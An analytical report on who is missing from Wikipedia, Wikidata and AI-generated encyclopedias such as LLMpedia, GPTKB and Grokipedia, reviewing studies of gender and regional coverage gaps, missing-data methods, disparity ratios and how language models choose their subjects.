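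Two studies from 2026 avoid many of these problems by taking a list of people from a source other than Wikipedia and checking which of them have an article. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar listed all 5,825 tenured or tenure-track biology professors at 146 leading US research universities. Dolan reports in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (2026) that 9.36% of the women had a biography in 2024, compared with 7.47% of the men. Men were ahead until 2018, and women overtook them in 2022.

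Seniority doesn't explain the reversal. Among full professors, 19.42% of women and 12.66% of men had a biography. The researchers also sorted everyone into 13 bands by h-index, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work. Women were more likely than men to have a biography in the nine higher bands, and there was no difference in the lower bands.

Women in Red probably caused much of this. Editors affiliated with the project created 78 of the 163 women's biographies that date from 2015 or later, according to the study's figures quoted in *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026). Without those 78, 5.7% of the women would have an article, less than the men's share. Other editors might have written some of them anyway, so this is the most the project could have contributed.

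Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red compiles lists of women who lack an article. Its page for 2026 shows new lists drawn from sources such as literary awards and an old biographical dictionary of celebrated women. The lists change which women editors consider, but not the notability test.

The study also found that the men with biographies had more publications and citations than the women, which the researchers take as a sign that men now need a stronger record. The averages alone don't establish this, because men in the sample publish more to begin with. The men above any cut-off would therefore have a higher average even if the cut-off were the same for everyone. The same caution applies to older research by Wagner and colleagues, who found that women on Wikipedia were more notable on average than men and inferred that women had to meet a higher standard. The comparison within h-index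 bands is better evidence because it compares people with similar records.

In 2026, Spagert and colleagues surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany. Bayer and Czarking0 report that women had about 40% higher odds than men of having a German Wikipedia biography, after adjustment for other factors. This advantage appeared only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The number of articles a professor had published and the awards they had won made no detectable difference. Press articles and an active professional network each helped a little.

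Both studies cover professors in rich countries, whose Wikipedia coverage campaigners have worked to improve for years. The biology study also leaves out anyone who retired or moved away before 2024. The results show that volunteers can close a gap in a well-documented field, but they provide little evidence about coverage of nurses, trade unionists or women who lived in the 18th century.

### People outside the West

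Neither Huq and Ciampaglia nor Martini broke down their results by country, so they can't show whether editors delete biographies of Kenyans more readily than those of Canadians. Other studies have examined who has an article and how prominent it is. Tisch and Pradel, whose work XOR'easter and Bayer list, studied the world's billionaires from 2010 to 2022 and found that English Wikipedia's coverage was biased by nationality as well as gender. Billionaires are a revealing group because great wealth attracts journalists nearly everywhere. Rollin and Lages, in a study that Bayer and Czarking0 list, ranked 237 articles on philosophers by the links between pages in nine language editions, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Western philosophers held a disproportionate share of the top places.

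The rule on sources could produce such gaps even if editors had no hostility towards foreigners. For example, a woman who leads the traders' association at a large market in Nigeria might be known throughout her city. A Yoruba radio station might interview her often, and two local newspapers without online archives might have published long profiles of her. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, sources can be in any language and don't have to be online, so in principle she would have a good case for a biography.

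Her case is much weaker in practice. An editor who searches for her in English finds nothing and nominates the article for deletion. Somebody then has about a week to find the old newspapers and describe them to people who may not be able to read them. The interviews hardly help, since editors tend to treat an interview as the person's own words. A market leader in Manchester with two profiles in the local press would not have this problem, because anyone in the discussion could quickly read them.

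Who edits Wikipedia also matters. ASBMB's *What's with Wikipedia and women?* cites a survey from about 2011 in which most editors of English Wikipedia lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or India. The survey is old, and India's inclusion shows that the divide is not simply between the West and everywhere else. Still, when a country has few editors, there are few who know which of its newspapers are reliable or who notice when a biography of someone from there is up for deletion.

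Language and gender can combine to make a biography less likely. An editor who signs as Jane wrote in a comment under the Signpost review that people with no coverage in English rarely get an article. She added that women are harder to trace in any language because many change their names when they marry and some conceal their age.

Fame at home may not be enough to keep a Wikipedia biography. In *Why do many Nigerians fail the Wikipedia notability criteria?*, Peoples Gazette (2023) reported that articles about popular Nigerians, including celebrities, are often deleted. This is consistent with a guideline that puts published coverage ahead of popularity. But without comparable rates for other countries, we can't tell whether Nigerian celebrities fare worse than celebrities elsewhere.

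Local coverage can also fail the test of independence. In one discussion that XOR'easter and Bayer quote, an editor dismissed an article in Dainik Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, because it read like a tribute to its subject. The editor may well have been right, but telling a flattering profile from an advertisement takes some knowledge of a country's press, and an editor without it may distrust both.

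A lack of sources can't be the whole explanation. Tripodi noticed that editors routinely nominated biographies of Gambian footballers for deletion even though international newspapers had covered the players extensively. This observation was preliminary and included no count, but it suggests a problem that better archives wouldn't solve.

Some of Wikipedia's notability criteria for particular fields work better across countries than others. Every country has a national government, so the presumption that national politicians are notable works about as well in Gambia as in Germany. But the criterion that counts an entry in a national biographical dictionary helps only people from countries that have one, and artists from countries with few museums will find it harder to meet the criterion of having work in several notable collections.

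### Telling the explanations apart

The studies do not rule out any of three explanations. Editors may hold women and people from some countries to a higher standard. Journalists and historians may have written less about them, so even editors who apply the rules fairly leave them out. Or women and people from those countries may have had less access to the careers that bring coverage.

All three explanations could be true at once, and a person could lose out at every stage. XOR'easter and Bayer stress the first two stages, careers and coverage, when they write that the encyclopedia "can only be as non-sexist as the least sexist institution".

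The biology study helps separate the effect of careers from other causes. Women held 36% of the posts and had 41% of the biographies, so editors and campaigners had more than made up for any disadvantage women faced on Wikipedia itself. Women still had a minority of the biographies because universities employ fewer of them. They were 47% of assistant professors but only 30% of full professors, the rank where biographies are most common, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have a Wikipedia Biography* (2026).

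To separate editors' choices from press coverage, researchers would need to record how much has been written about each person before looking at Wikipedia. For example, they could list the conductors of professional orchestras in twenty countries and collect the independent articles about each one in every language. If women and men with similar coverage were equally likely to have a biography, the remaining gap would come from the press or from who gets to conduct. If they were not, part of the gap would arise on Wikipedia, perhaps from prejudice or perhaps because nobody had thought to write the articles. Choosing the starting population is also difficult, because a list of conductors already excludes people whom no orchestra would hire.

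An experiment could isolate prejudice more cleanly. Researchers could ask volunteer editors to assess draft biographies away from the live site, showing each draft to half the editors under a woman's name and to the other half under a man's. The sources and achievements would be identical, so a difference in the verdicts could come only from the name. None of the studies above ran this experiment.

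The design would need a second version to test the effect of region, keeping the name the same and changing the language of the sources. If editors accept a Nigerian trader based on two English profiles but reject her when the same profiles are in Yoruba, translation would help her more than a campaign against prejudice. If they reject her in both cases but accept a trader from Manchester with the same two profiles, translation would not help her.

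## Who is missing from Wikidata, and how can the gap be measured?

English Wikipedia has about two million biographies. Its companion graph, Wikidata, had entries for 10,298,074 people in autumn 2022, according to a query in *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, a set of university teaching slides from UMBC. Most of these people therefore have no English Wikipedia biography, so arguments over which biographies to delete from English Wikipedia can't explain who is in Wikidata and who isn't.

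Wikidata began in 2012 and had more than 117 million entries by December 2025, according to Saletti, Consonni and colleagues in *DIVINWD*. Over 45 million of them describe scientific publications. An entry has a name and usually a short description, in one or more languages, followed by statements that each give one fact, such as (citizenship, Nigeria). Editors can add a source or a detail like a date to a statement. They can also mark a value as unknown, which is different from leaving it out.

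Software can use these statements without interpreting any prose. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) lists search engines, question answering and large language models among the systems that draw on such graphs. Suppose someone asks an assistant which women lead traders' associations in Nigeria, and the assistant turns the question into a Wikidata query. The market leader described earlier could be missing from the answer because she has no entry, or because her entry doesn't give her citizenship.

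### Missing people and missing facts

Researchers use the term "content gap" for both problems. Ripoll and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata and found gaps ranging from entirely missing subjects to small omissions in existing entries.

A count can easily make missing facts look like missing entries. Suppose 100 Canadian and 100 Kenyan novelists all have entries, but editors have stated the citizenship of 60 of the Canadians and only 20 of the Kenyans. A count by citizenship finds 80 novelists, 75% of them Canadian. Wikidata then seems to leave out Kenyans, even though all 200 novelists have entries. Editors could fix this by adding the 120 missing citizenship statements, without writing any new entries.

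A program can measure missingness, the absence of a fact from an existing entry, by listing the entries that lack that fact. Finding people who have no entry requires a list from another source. *Wikidata as a Knowledge Base for People of the Greco-Roman World* (2026) compares about 30,000 ancient people retrieved from Wikidata with a random sample from a standard German encyclopedia of antiquity. This method can only find missing people whom the encyclopedia's editors chose to include.

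### The 2026 audit

The broadest recent audit, *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026), covers 6,505,428 people whose records Kronk downloaded on 6 August 2026.

| Fact | Entries that give it | What those entries show |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.28% | 28.71% women, 71.27% men, 0.02% nonbinary or trans |
| Citizenship | 38.26% | About 53% of statements name a country in Western Europe or North America |
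| Birthplace that Kronk could classify | 28.33% | 2.48% rural |
| Ethnic group | 1.20% | 22.4% African American, 18.2% Han Chinese |
| Sexual orientation | 0.23% | 75.5% not heterosexual |

The last column describes only the people in the middle column. The table doesn't show that 53% of the people in Wikidata are Western, because more than 60% of them have no stated citizenship. The 53% is also a share of citizenship statements rather than people, so a person with several citizenships counts several times. Kronk found 5,178,210 citizenship statements on 2,489,203 entries, or about two each.

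Women's share also varies widely by occupation, from 11.2% of physicists to 50.15% of opera singers and 81.4% of nurses. Of the entries, 88.1% have a description in English, but only 8.4% have one in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili.

Kronk's total is less than two-thirds of the 2022 count. The 2022 query may have counted some people twice, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly four million. Every entry in Kronk's data has an English name, so the download may have left out people without one, although Kronk describes no such filter. If so, people known mainly in other languages would be missing, and the audit would exaggerate the Western share. Kronk's margin of error for women's share, 0.04 percentage points, doesn't account for such omissions.

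### Are the facts missing at random?

How well the stated facts represent the missing ones depends on why they are missing. Kronk uses a standard classification with three possibilities.

Facts are missing completely at random if every entry is equally likely to lack them. For example, if a computer fault erased birthplaces from random entries, the remaining birthplaces would be a fair sample.

Facts are "missing at random" when their absence depends only on other information in the record. For example, people with few Wikipedia articles might be more likely to lack a birthplace, but among people with the same number of articles, those born in villages and those born in cities would lack one equally often. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people with similar coverage.

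Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is recorded depends on the value itself. Sexual orientation is the clearest case, because editors seldom record that someone is heterosexual. Whether other orientations appear over-represented or under-represented therefore depends on how the blanks are treated. Other orientations make up 75.5% of the stated values, about six times their share of roughly 12% in the survey baseline that Kronk uses. When Kronk assumed that everyone without a statement was heterosexual, the share of other orientations fell to 0.15%, far below the baseline.

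Data on ethnic group may have the same problem. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) describes reporting bias, the general tendency to mention what seems unusual and leave out the rest. An editor who thinks of white as the default may record ethnicity only for people who aren't white.

Kronk first applied Little's test, which groups entries by the facts they lack and checks whether the groups differ in the facts they have. If entries without a birthplace had the same mix of genders and occupations as the rest, the birthplaces could plausibly be missing by pure chance. The test ruled out pure chance for all seven properties Kronk examined, but with millions of entries, even trivial differences can produce this result.

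Kronk then took 200,000 random entries and fitted a logistic regression for each property:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the fact is missing. Each x is something known about the person, such as their gender, whether they were born after 1900 or how many Wikipedia articles cover them, and each β is its weight. Kronk concluded that gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation were probably missing at random, while sexual orientation and ethnic group probably were not. Kronk acknowledges that the regressions can't prove this, because proof would require the missing values. The paper doesn't give the weights, so it doesn't show whether women's entries are more likely than men's to lack a citizenship.

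A cruder check for gender needs no assumptions about the people whose gender isn't stated. Women would have 43% of the entries in Kronk's data if all of those people were women and 23% if none were, so they are a minority either way.

### The disparity ratio

To compare gaps of different kinds, Kronk uses a disparity ratio:

disparity ratio = group's share of the record / group's share of the comparison population

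A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of entries equals its share of the population. For women it is 28.71 / 50 = 0.57, so they have 57 entries for every 100 they would have at parity. Kronk calls a gap severe if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. The upper limit doesn't work for large groups, because a group that makes up half the population can't score above 2 even if it fills the whole record. Men, at 1.43, could therefore never count as severely over-represented.

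Two of the ratios that Kronk prints don't match the shares in the same paper.

| Group | Share of the record | Share of the comparison population | Ratio from these shares | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.71% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Western Europe and North America | 53% | 14% | 3.8 | 5.50 |
| Born in a rural place | 2.48% | 27.4% | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The printed 5.50 would be correct if the Western share were 77%. The remaining 23% would then give everyone else a ratio of 0.27, which Kronk prints for the Global South, so both ratios may come from a different grouping or an earlier version of the data. Dividing the rural births by everyone with a stated birthplace, including those whose birthplace Kronk couldn't classify, would give the 0.07. The ratios of 3.8 and 0.09 are safer to use because readers can check them against the published shares, and both are still severe by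 Kronk's definition.

The rural gap is less certain than either ratio suggests. Another 508,270 people had a birthplace that Kronk couldn't classify, in some cases because it had no map coordinates. Kronk recommends adding coordinates to the entries for villages and small towns, which suggests that many of the unclassified birthplaces are rural. If all of them were, the rural share would be 23.6% and the ratio 0.86. Kronk also classified places as they were at a single point in time, so a person born in a village that later became a suburb could count as urban.

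A ratio also depends on the comparison population. Among the US biology professors discussed earlier, women have 41% of the Wikipedia biographies. That makes them over-represented compared with their 36% share of the posts (a ratio of 1.14), but under-represented compared with their half of the world's population (0.82).

### Why earlier counts differ

In *Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, Klein and Konieczny (2015) built an index of gender inequality called WIGI. They found that Wikidata had entries for 2,561,999 people in October 2014, and that women were 15.6% of those with a known gender. This figure alone does not show that women's share has nearly doubled since then.

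The counts in between make this doubtful. Zhang and Terveen (2021), in *Quantifying the Gap*, put women's share at just under 22%, but *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* gives 18% for May 2022. Women's share is unlikely to have fallen that far in about a year, so the two counts probably covered different sets of people. Some differences come only from whether a count includes people with no stated gender. Kraft and Usbeck cite a study in which 20% of people were women, 70% were men and about 10% had no stated gender. Leaving out that last group raises women's share to 22%.

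Wikidata's population has also changed. In 2014, 99% of the people in it had an article in at least one Wikipedia, so a count of Wikidata was close to a count of Wikipedia's biographies. Since then, volunteers have imported scientific papers in bulk, so who has an entry now depends partly on which databases someone had time to load. Saletti and colleagues found entries for 867,392 authors, even though they included only papers whose authors all had entries. About 70% of the recent authors were men, judging partly by their names. Men made up a larger share of Wikidata as a whole in 2021, so adding such authors would raise women's share even if nobody was trying to close the gap. Volunteers later suspended large imports of papers because Wikidata was nearing its technical limits.

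Citizenship counts have similar problems. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, found that 57.1% of people were European and 16.5% North American, which is 6.5 and 3.0 times those regions' shares of the world's population (8.8% and 5.45%). Africa's share appears as 0.00% because the study counted only the 50 most common countries, none of which was African. The study also compared people from every period of history with today's population, as Shaik and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would leave out the dead or use historical populations.

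Shaik and colleagues sorted the 50 most common ethnic groups into races and classed 37.6% of the people as white. Ripoll and colleagues misread this as a share of all the people in Wikidata. It covers only those with a stated ethnic group, who are about one in 83 of the people in Kronk's data.

### Who has a thin entry?

People who have entries can still be poorly covered. Zhang and Terveen found that entries about women and men were similar in quality, which suggests that women's main disadvantage in Wikidata is having fewer entries. People outside the West seem to have both fewer entries and lower-quality ones.

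Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, scored Wikidata entries about writers on six measures, including how well editors had sourced them, how many other entries linked to them and how many languages they covered. They then used a statistical program to sort the entries into stubs, a middle group and rich entries.

| Writers | Entries | Stubs | Rich entries |
|---|---|---|---|
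| Nigerian women | 426 | 66% | 1% |
| Nigerian men | 1,396 | 80% | 1% |
| British women | 4,649 | about a third | 15% |
| British men | 7,996 | about a third | 24% |

Nigeria has more than three times as many people as Britain but about a seventh as many writers in Wikidata, and their entries contain much less information. Women are only 23% of the Nigerian writers, but their entries are less likely than men's to be stubs. Nwachukwu and colleagues suggest that campaigns to improve coverage of women may be the reason. The real gap between the countries could be wider, because the study selected writers by their stated citizenship and so missed entries too sparse to include one.

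Nwachukwu and colleagues give three possible causes for a thin entry: editors may have neglected the person, there may be few published sources, or Wikidata's properties may be a poor fit for the subject. Their scores don't show which cause applies. Ripoll and colleagues similarly distinguish gaps that arise within Wikidata from gaps that come from society or its sources. They place the gender gap mostly in the second group and the gap found in a study of artists in the first. Western artists in that study had about four times as many statements as others, but a shortage of published sources could also produce that difference.

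Good official records help with only some facts. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) examined 4,325 speakers and found that 98–100% of the entries included basic facts such as gender, date of birth and party, but only about 24% listed where the person had studied.

### From the graph to the answer

Kraft and Usbeck trace how such gaps reach the software that uses a knowledge graph. Contributors, who are mostly white men in Wikipedia's case, write about what they know. Programs that extract names from text also introduce errors, and several older ones made more mistakes with women's names or non-white names.

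The gaps can then grow when a model learns from the graph. One common method, TransE, turns every entity and relation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It adjusts the numbers until, for a true triple, the subject plus the relation comes close to the object:

*h* + *r* ≈ *t*

To guess someone's occupation, the program adds the numbers for that person (their embedding) to those for "has occupation" and looks for the occupation with the closest numbers. If most of the businesspeople in the graph are men, training may place men nearer to that occupation. In one experiment that Kraft and Usbeck describe, the strongest analogy was that woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson. The researchers also compared the embeddings with the graph and found that training had exaggerated the imbalance.

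Adding more women to the training data doesn't reliably solve this. When another team balanced the five most common occupations by gender, the model predicted more women, but its predictions were further from the actual proportions. The imbalance may also vary by region. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) grouped people by region and found unequal numbers of men and women in every one.

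An assistant that looks facts up avoids the distortions of embeddings, but it can't find people by facts their entries lack. In Klein and Konieczny's data, only 951,101 of the 2.56 million people with entries had a stated gender, a date of birth and enough information to link them to a culture. A search that relied on all three would have missed the other 63%.

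## How does a language model choose its subjects when it writes an encyclopedia?

Many volunteers and several large imports shaped Wikidata, so it is hard to say who decided to leave out a particular person. LLMpedia's choices are easier to trace because a single language model makes nearly all of them, and because Saeed and Razniewski published the prompts, the articles and a count of the names that remained after each step. They ran the program separately with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

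### From one engineer to a million articles

The program starts with a queue that holds one name, Vannevar Bush. It then repeats these steps for each name in the queue:

1. The model proposes six or seven section headings, writes an article under them and marks the names in it as links.
2. The program collects the links and simplifies their spelling, so that "U.S." and "US" become the same name. It drops any name that already belongs to an accepted subject.
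3. The model decides which of the remaining names deserve an article.
4. The program compares the embedding of each accepted name with those of existing subjects. If two are very close, the model looks at a short description of each and decides whether they are the same thing, like Deutschland and Germany.
5. The surviving names join the back of the queue.

Suppose an article on a wartime laboratory links to its director and to a chemist called Ada Lorne. The director already has an article, so the program drops that link. Lorne doesn't have one yet, so the model decides whether she deserves one. If it accepts her, she gets an article of roughly 700 words, and the people named in it become candidates. If it rejects her, she can become a candidate again only when another article links to her.

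These second chances favour well-connected people. The model judges each name alongside the other links from the same article, so its answer may vary from one article to the next. If it accepted Lorne half the time, she would have a 50% chance of getting her own article if one article linked to her, and a 94% chance if four did. An equally accomplished chemist who worked alone might get only one chance.

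### What the filter asks

The filter's single true-or-false answer covers both whether a candidate is a true named entity and whether it is "worthy of a standalone encyclopedia entry".

The filter's rejections are hard to interpret. The model might reject "engineer" because it isn't a name and Ada Lorne because she seems unimportant, but the program's log would record both as "not a named entity". Saeed and Razniewski introduced the filter mainly to keep out generic terms, which produce thin and repetitive articles. The rejects in their worked example are "engineer", "inventor", "science administrator" and "History of Vannevar Bush", none of which is a person. The filter's rejection rate is therefore only an upper limit on how often the model rejected a real person or thing as unimportant, and the true rate could be much lower.

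### How many candidates the filter rejects

| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written | 1,008,947 | 120,139 | 120,100 |
| Links in all articles | 70.2 million | 6.5 million | 9.8 million |
| Links the program processed | 12.5 million | 2.0 million | 4.3 million |
| Left after merging repeats | 2.29 million | 0.86 million | 1.25 million |
| Left after the filter | 1.65 million | 0.44 million | 0.68 million |
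| Left after the second merge | 1.12 million | 0.40 million | 0.50 million |
| Added to the queue | 1.06 million | 0.40 million | 0.50 million |
| Share rejected by the filter | 28% | 48% | 45% |
| Same, without unreadable replies | 28% | 48% | 30% |

GPT-5-mini's articles contain 70.2 million links, but only 1.06 million names entered the queue. This difference does not mean that the model rejected the other 69 million.

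Saeed and Razniewski's own counts suggest that the first drop, from 70.2 million links to 12.5 million, came mostly from the program's computing limit, although they attribute it to tidying up the links within articles. The limit meant that the program followed the links in only 174,100 articles. The remaining 12.5 million links work out to about 72 for each of those articles, close to the average of 70 for all the articles, so the missing 58 million are mostly links that the program never followed.

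Most of the links that the program processed and then removed were repeats. About 10.2 million pointed to subjects it had already accepted. The second merge removed another 530,000, mostly different names for the same thing, and combined 1,814 of them into the University of Oxford. The filter removed about 640,000 candidates, 6% of the total loss at this stage. That count may include some names more than once, because a rejected name can come up again.

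Llama rejected 30% of the candidates it judged, about the same as GPT-5-mini. The filter's recorded rejection rate for Llama is much higher because nearly half of its rejections, 270,157 in all, happened when the program could not read the model's reply. The program then dropped every name in that batch, even though the main description of LLMpedia implies that a name is dropped only after a negative verdict. DeepSeek had few such failures, so its rate stays at 48% without them.

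DeepSeek still might not have a higher standard for choosing subjects. GPT-5-mini's run was more than eight times as long, and a longer run reaches more obscure subjects. Each model also judged links from its own articles, so a model that links many generic terms will have more to reject. To compare their standards, researchers would have to give all three models the same list of names.

### Facts in place of articles

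Hu, Nguyen and colleagues had already used this kind of loop in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) to create GPTKB, the graph that LLMpedia builds on. They also started from Vannevar Bush, but asked the model, GPT-4o-mini, for triples instead of an article. If it returned (Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett), Everett became a new subject and they prompted the model for facts about it. In the prompt, they suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others.

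GPTKB selects subjects mostly by whether the model has any information about them, because the model is supposed to return an empty list when it has none. The prompts, which Giordano and Razniewski (2025) reprint in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, don't test whether a subject is worth including, only whether a phrase is a named entity rather than something like a date or a web address. Hu and colleagues queried the model on about 5.8 million candidates and got facts about only half of them. Some of the others probably weren't named entities, since the prompt calls for an empty list in that case too.

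Models don't always detect when they lack information about a subject. Some of GPTKB's entities were made up by the model, such as a supposed fictional character called "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Hu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 entities against web search results and could confirm that about 74% existed, with a higher rate for people than for fictional characters.

GPTKB leaves out an obscure person if the model returns no facts about her. LLMpedia's general writing prompt doesn't give the model the option of returning nothing, so once the filter accepts her, the model has to write a full article even if it has little information about her. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from GPT-5-mini's articles against Wikipedia, for subjects that Wikipedia covers. They found no evidence for 4% of the claims in articles one link away from Bush and 43% of the claims in articles six links away.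 Wikipedia contradicted no more than 2% at any distance. The articles on remote subjects may well be mostly true, but readers often have no easy way to check.

### Do different models choose the same people?

Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. The lists covered about 280,000 different subjects, of which only 20,417 (7.3%) appeared on all three. These shared subjects made up 17% of each list. They were mostly well known, and 94% had a Wikipedia article, compared with 71–72% in samples drawn separately for each model.

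The models started from the same person, so the starting point can't explain why their lists differ. Saeed and Razniewski also rule out chance, citing experiments by Giordano and Razniewski, and conclude that the models know about different things. But those experiments rule out chance less firmly than Saeed and Razniewski suggest.

Giordano and Razniewski used GPTKB's method on topics narrow enough for a run to finish by itself. For ancient Babylon, they ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times with identical settings. They then repeated the experiment with different starting subjects, more randomness in the model's output, different models and different languages. To compare two runs, they divided the number of names in both lists by the number in either:

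overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They also measured how many names had a close match in the other run, which allows for variations in wording.

| What differed between runs | Overlap of exact names | Names with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting subject | 0.33 | 58% |
| More randomness | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28% |

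The starting subject made no difference, even though the ten choices ranged from King Hammurabi to minor deities. But two runs of the same model with the same settings shared only a third of their names. Changing the model lowered the overlap only slightly, to 27%.

In LLMpedia, the overlap between any two models was 0.15 to 0.17, lower than in the Babylon runs. This could reflect real differences in what the models know, or it could be because the program compared unfinished runs on every possible topic. Running GPT-5-mini twice, starting from Vannevar Bush both times, would help to explain the low overlap. If the two lists overlapped by 0.2, chance would account for most of the disagreement between models. An overlap of 0.6 would mean that the choice of model matters a lot.

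Chance affects obscure subjects most. In the Babylon runs, the overlap was 0.22 for names with no Wikidata entry and 0.51 for the quarter of names with the most Wikidata statements. Real people can gain or lose an entry by chance. In two runs about the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* with the same instructions, the actor Aarti Mann appeared only in the first and the comedian Bob Newhart only in the second.

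Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 names that were in one Babylon run but not in the next. Ten were missing because the second run never reached the subjects that had led to them. For example, Tushratta, a king of Mitanni, had been linked to three other subjects in the first run, and all three were missing from the second. Another five names appeared in the second run in a slightly different form. The model had classified the same phrase differently in only two cases.

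One remedy is to run the program several times and keep only the names that come up in every run. Giordano and Razniewski found that this made the results more stable, raising the share of close matches from 58% to 75%. But keeping only the names common to three runs cut the list from about 1,670 to between 564 and 689. Obscure names vary most between runs, so they are the most likely to disappear. Someone who wanted better coverage of little-known people would instead keep every name that appeared in any run, then check which were real.

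The prompt language made the largest difference. The same model found about 1,670 entities when prompted in English, 859 in Arabic, 412 in Turkish and 6,016 in Russian. The Italian run had passed 11,000 when the researchers stopped it, largely because the model kept rewording the names of things it had already listed. Automatic translation accounts for some of the low overlap between languages, but an encyclopedia built from English prompts, like LLMpedia, may still leave out people the same model would have mentioned if prompted in another language.

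### Subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover

Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 subjects from GPT-5-mini's million articles and found no Wikipedia article for 433 of them. Wikipedia's coverage fell with distance from Vannevar Bush, from 92% of the sampled subjects two links away to 51% of those six links away.

This shows that the model wasn't simply reproducing Wikipedia's list of subjects, but not that it found 43% more people who deserved an article. The sample also includes organisations, places and works, which the figures don't separate from people. The figures also don't show how many of the new subjects are women or come from outside the West, although Saeed and Razniewski cite a finding that GPTKB represents women better than Wikipedia does.

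Some of the 433 subjects may not exist. Saeed and Razniewski searched for them on a list of trusted websites, including government sites, universities and news agencies, and found usable evidence for 311. For these, the evidence supported about 58% of the model's claims and contradicted fewer than 1%. The other 122 could be invented, or real but poorly documented. A local organiser whom no trusted website has covered would look the same in this test as a person the model made up.

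### Giving the model a political outlook

The wording of an instruction can also change who receives attention. In separate runs on narrower topics, Saeed and Razniewski gave each model one of three personas. They instructed the left-leaning persona to foreground "structural inequality and marginalized perspectives", the conservative one to emphasise "institutional continuity" and traditional values, and the third to write neutrally and base its writing on evidence.

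They then compared articles on the same subjects under each persona, using word lists to measure emphasis. In articles about the US civil rights movement, models with the left-leaning persona were more likely to name grassroots organisers such as Bayard Rustin and Fannie Lou Hamer, while models with the conservative persona referred more to Congress and to presidents such as Lincoln and Kennedy. The evidence is stronger for the shift towards institutions. Conservative articles used about 1.8 more words per 1,000 from the list of established leaders and institutions, a statistically significant difference. The difference for organisers was either not significant or smaller than one word per 1,000.

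The word lists are crude, since the list for organisers includes "cotton" and "plantation" and the one for institutions includes "education". The models were also doing roughly what the personas asked, so the experiment shows that they follow such instructions, not that they have a hidden political bias. Factual accuracy hardly changed between personas. Among claims that the evidence could confirm or refute, the share that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Fact-checking the articles would therefore not reveal that one version gave the organisers less prominence.

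The comparison used only subjects that all three personas had covered, so it can't show whether anyone gained or lost an article. This could easily happen, because the persona was part of the filtering prompt as well as the writing prompt, and people whom the articles mention less often have fewer chances to become candidates.

### Grokipedia's undisclosed choices

xAI, the company behind Grok, hasn't disclosed how it selects subjects for Grokipedia, so researchers have had to infer its method by comparing the finished encyclopedia with Wikipedia.

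Readership seems to have mattered most in determining which Wikipedia subjects Grokipedia covered. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia launched with about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia versions of those articles received 69% of English Wikipedia's page views. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* used a logistic regression to hold references, edits and reverts (edits that undo someone else's change) constant. It estimated that a Wikipedia page with below-average readership had a 0.5% chance of being in Grokipedia, compared with 83% for a page in the most-read group.

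This would have disadvantaged people whose Wikipedia biographies have few readers. Even if the leader of the Nigerian traders' association had won the argument over her Wikipedia article, she would probably still have been missing from Grokipedia at launch. Readers in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia accounted for 95% of the views of the selected articles. English Wikipedia's readers may already be concentrated in those countries, so this figure alone doesn't show that Grokipedia made the imbalance worse.

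Choosing subjects by readership also makes little use of one of Grok's strengths. Adair, despite finding many errors, thinks Grokipedia shows that AI is good at digging up details from obscure parts of the internet. Saeed and Razniewski found traces of the model's calls to outside tools in one published article, which suggests it looks things up while writing. A system that can search the web could write about people Wikipedia has overlooked, but nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles shared a title with a Wikipedia page.

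The tilt towards biographies that some accounts mention is in which articles Grok rewrote, not in which ones it included. Many Grokipedia articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, and researchers treat a missing notice as a sign that Grok rewrote the article. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, *What did Elon change?* found that the notice was missing disproportionately from biographies and from articles on politics, society and history. It was also missing from 93% of articles on controversial topics, compared with 44% of all articles. A missing notice does not prove that an article was rewritten, since one on an Indian power station had no notice but reproduced Wikipedia's text, including a typing error.

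*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* found that Grok was most likely to rewrite articles with many references. It was also more likely to rewrite articles with editorial disputes, and less likely to rewrite widely read ones. A famous person was therefore more likely to be included, but Grok was less likely to rewrite their article than that of a less famous person whose page was similarly well referenced and disputed.

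Rewriting can change how a biography reads. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 US politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's, but this was true of only about half of the Democrats. Grokipedia's biographies of the most conservative politicians were further to the right than Wikipedia's, and those of the most liberal were further to the left.

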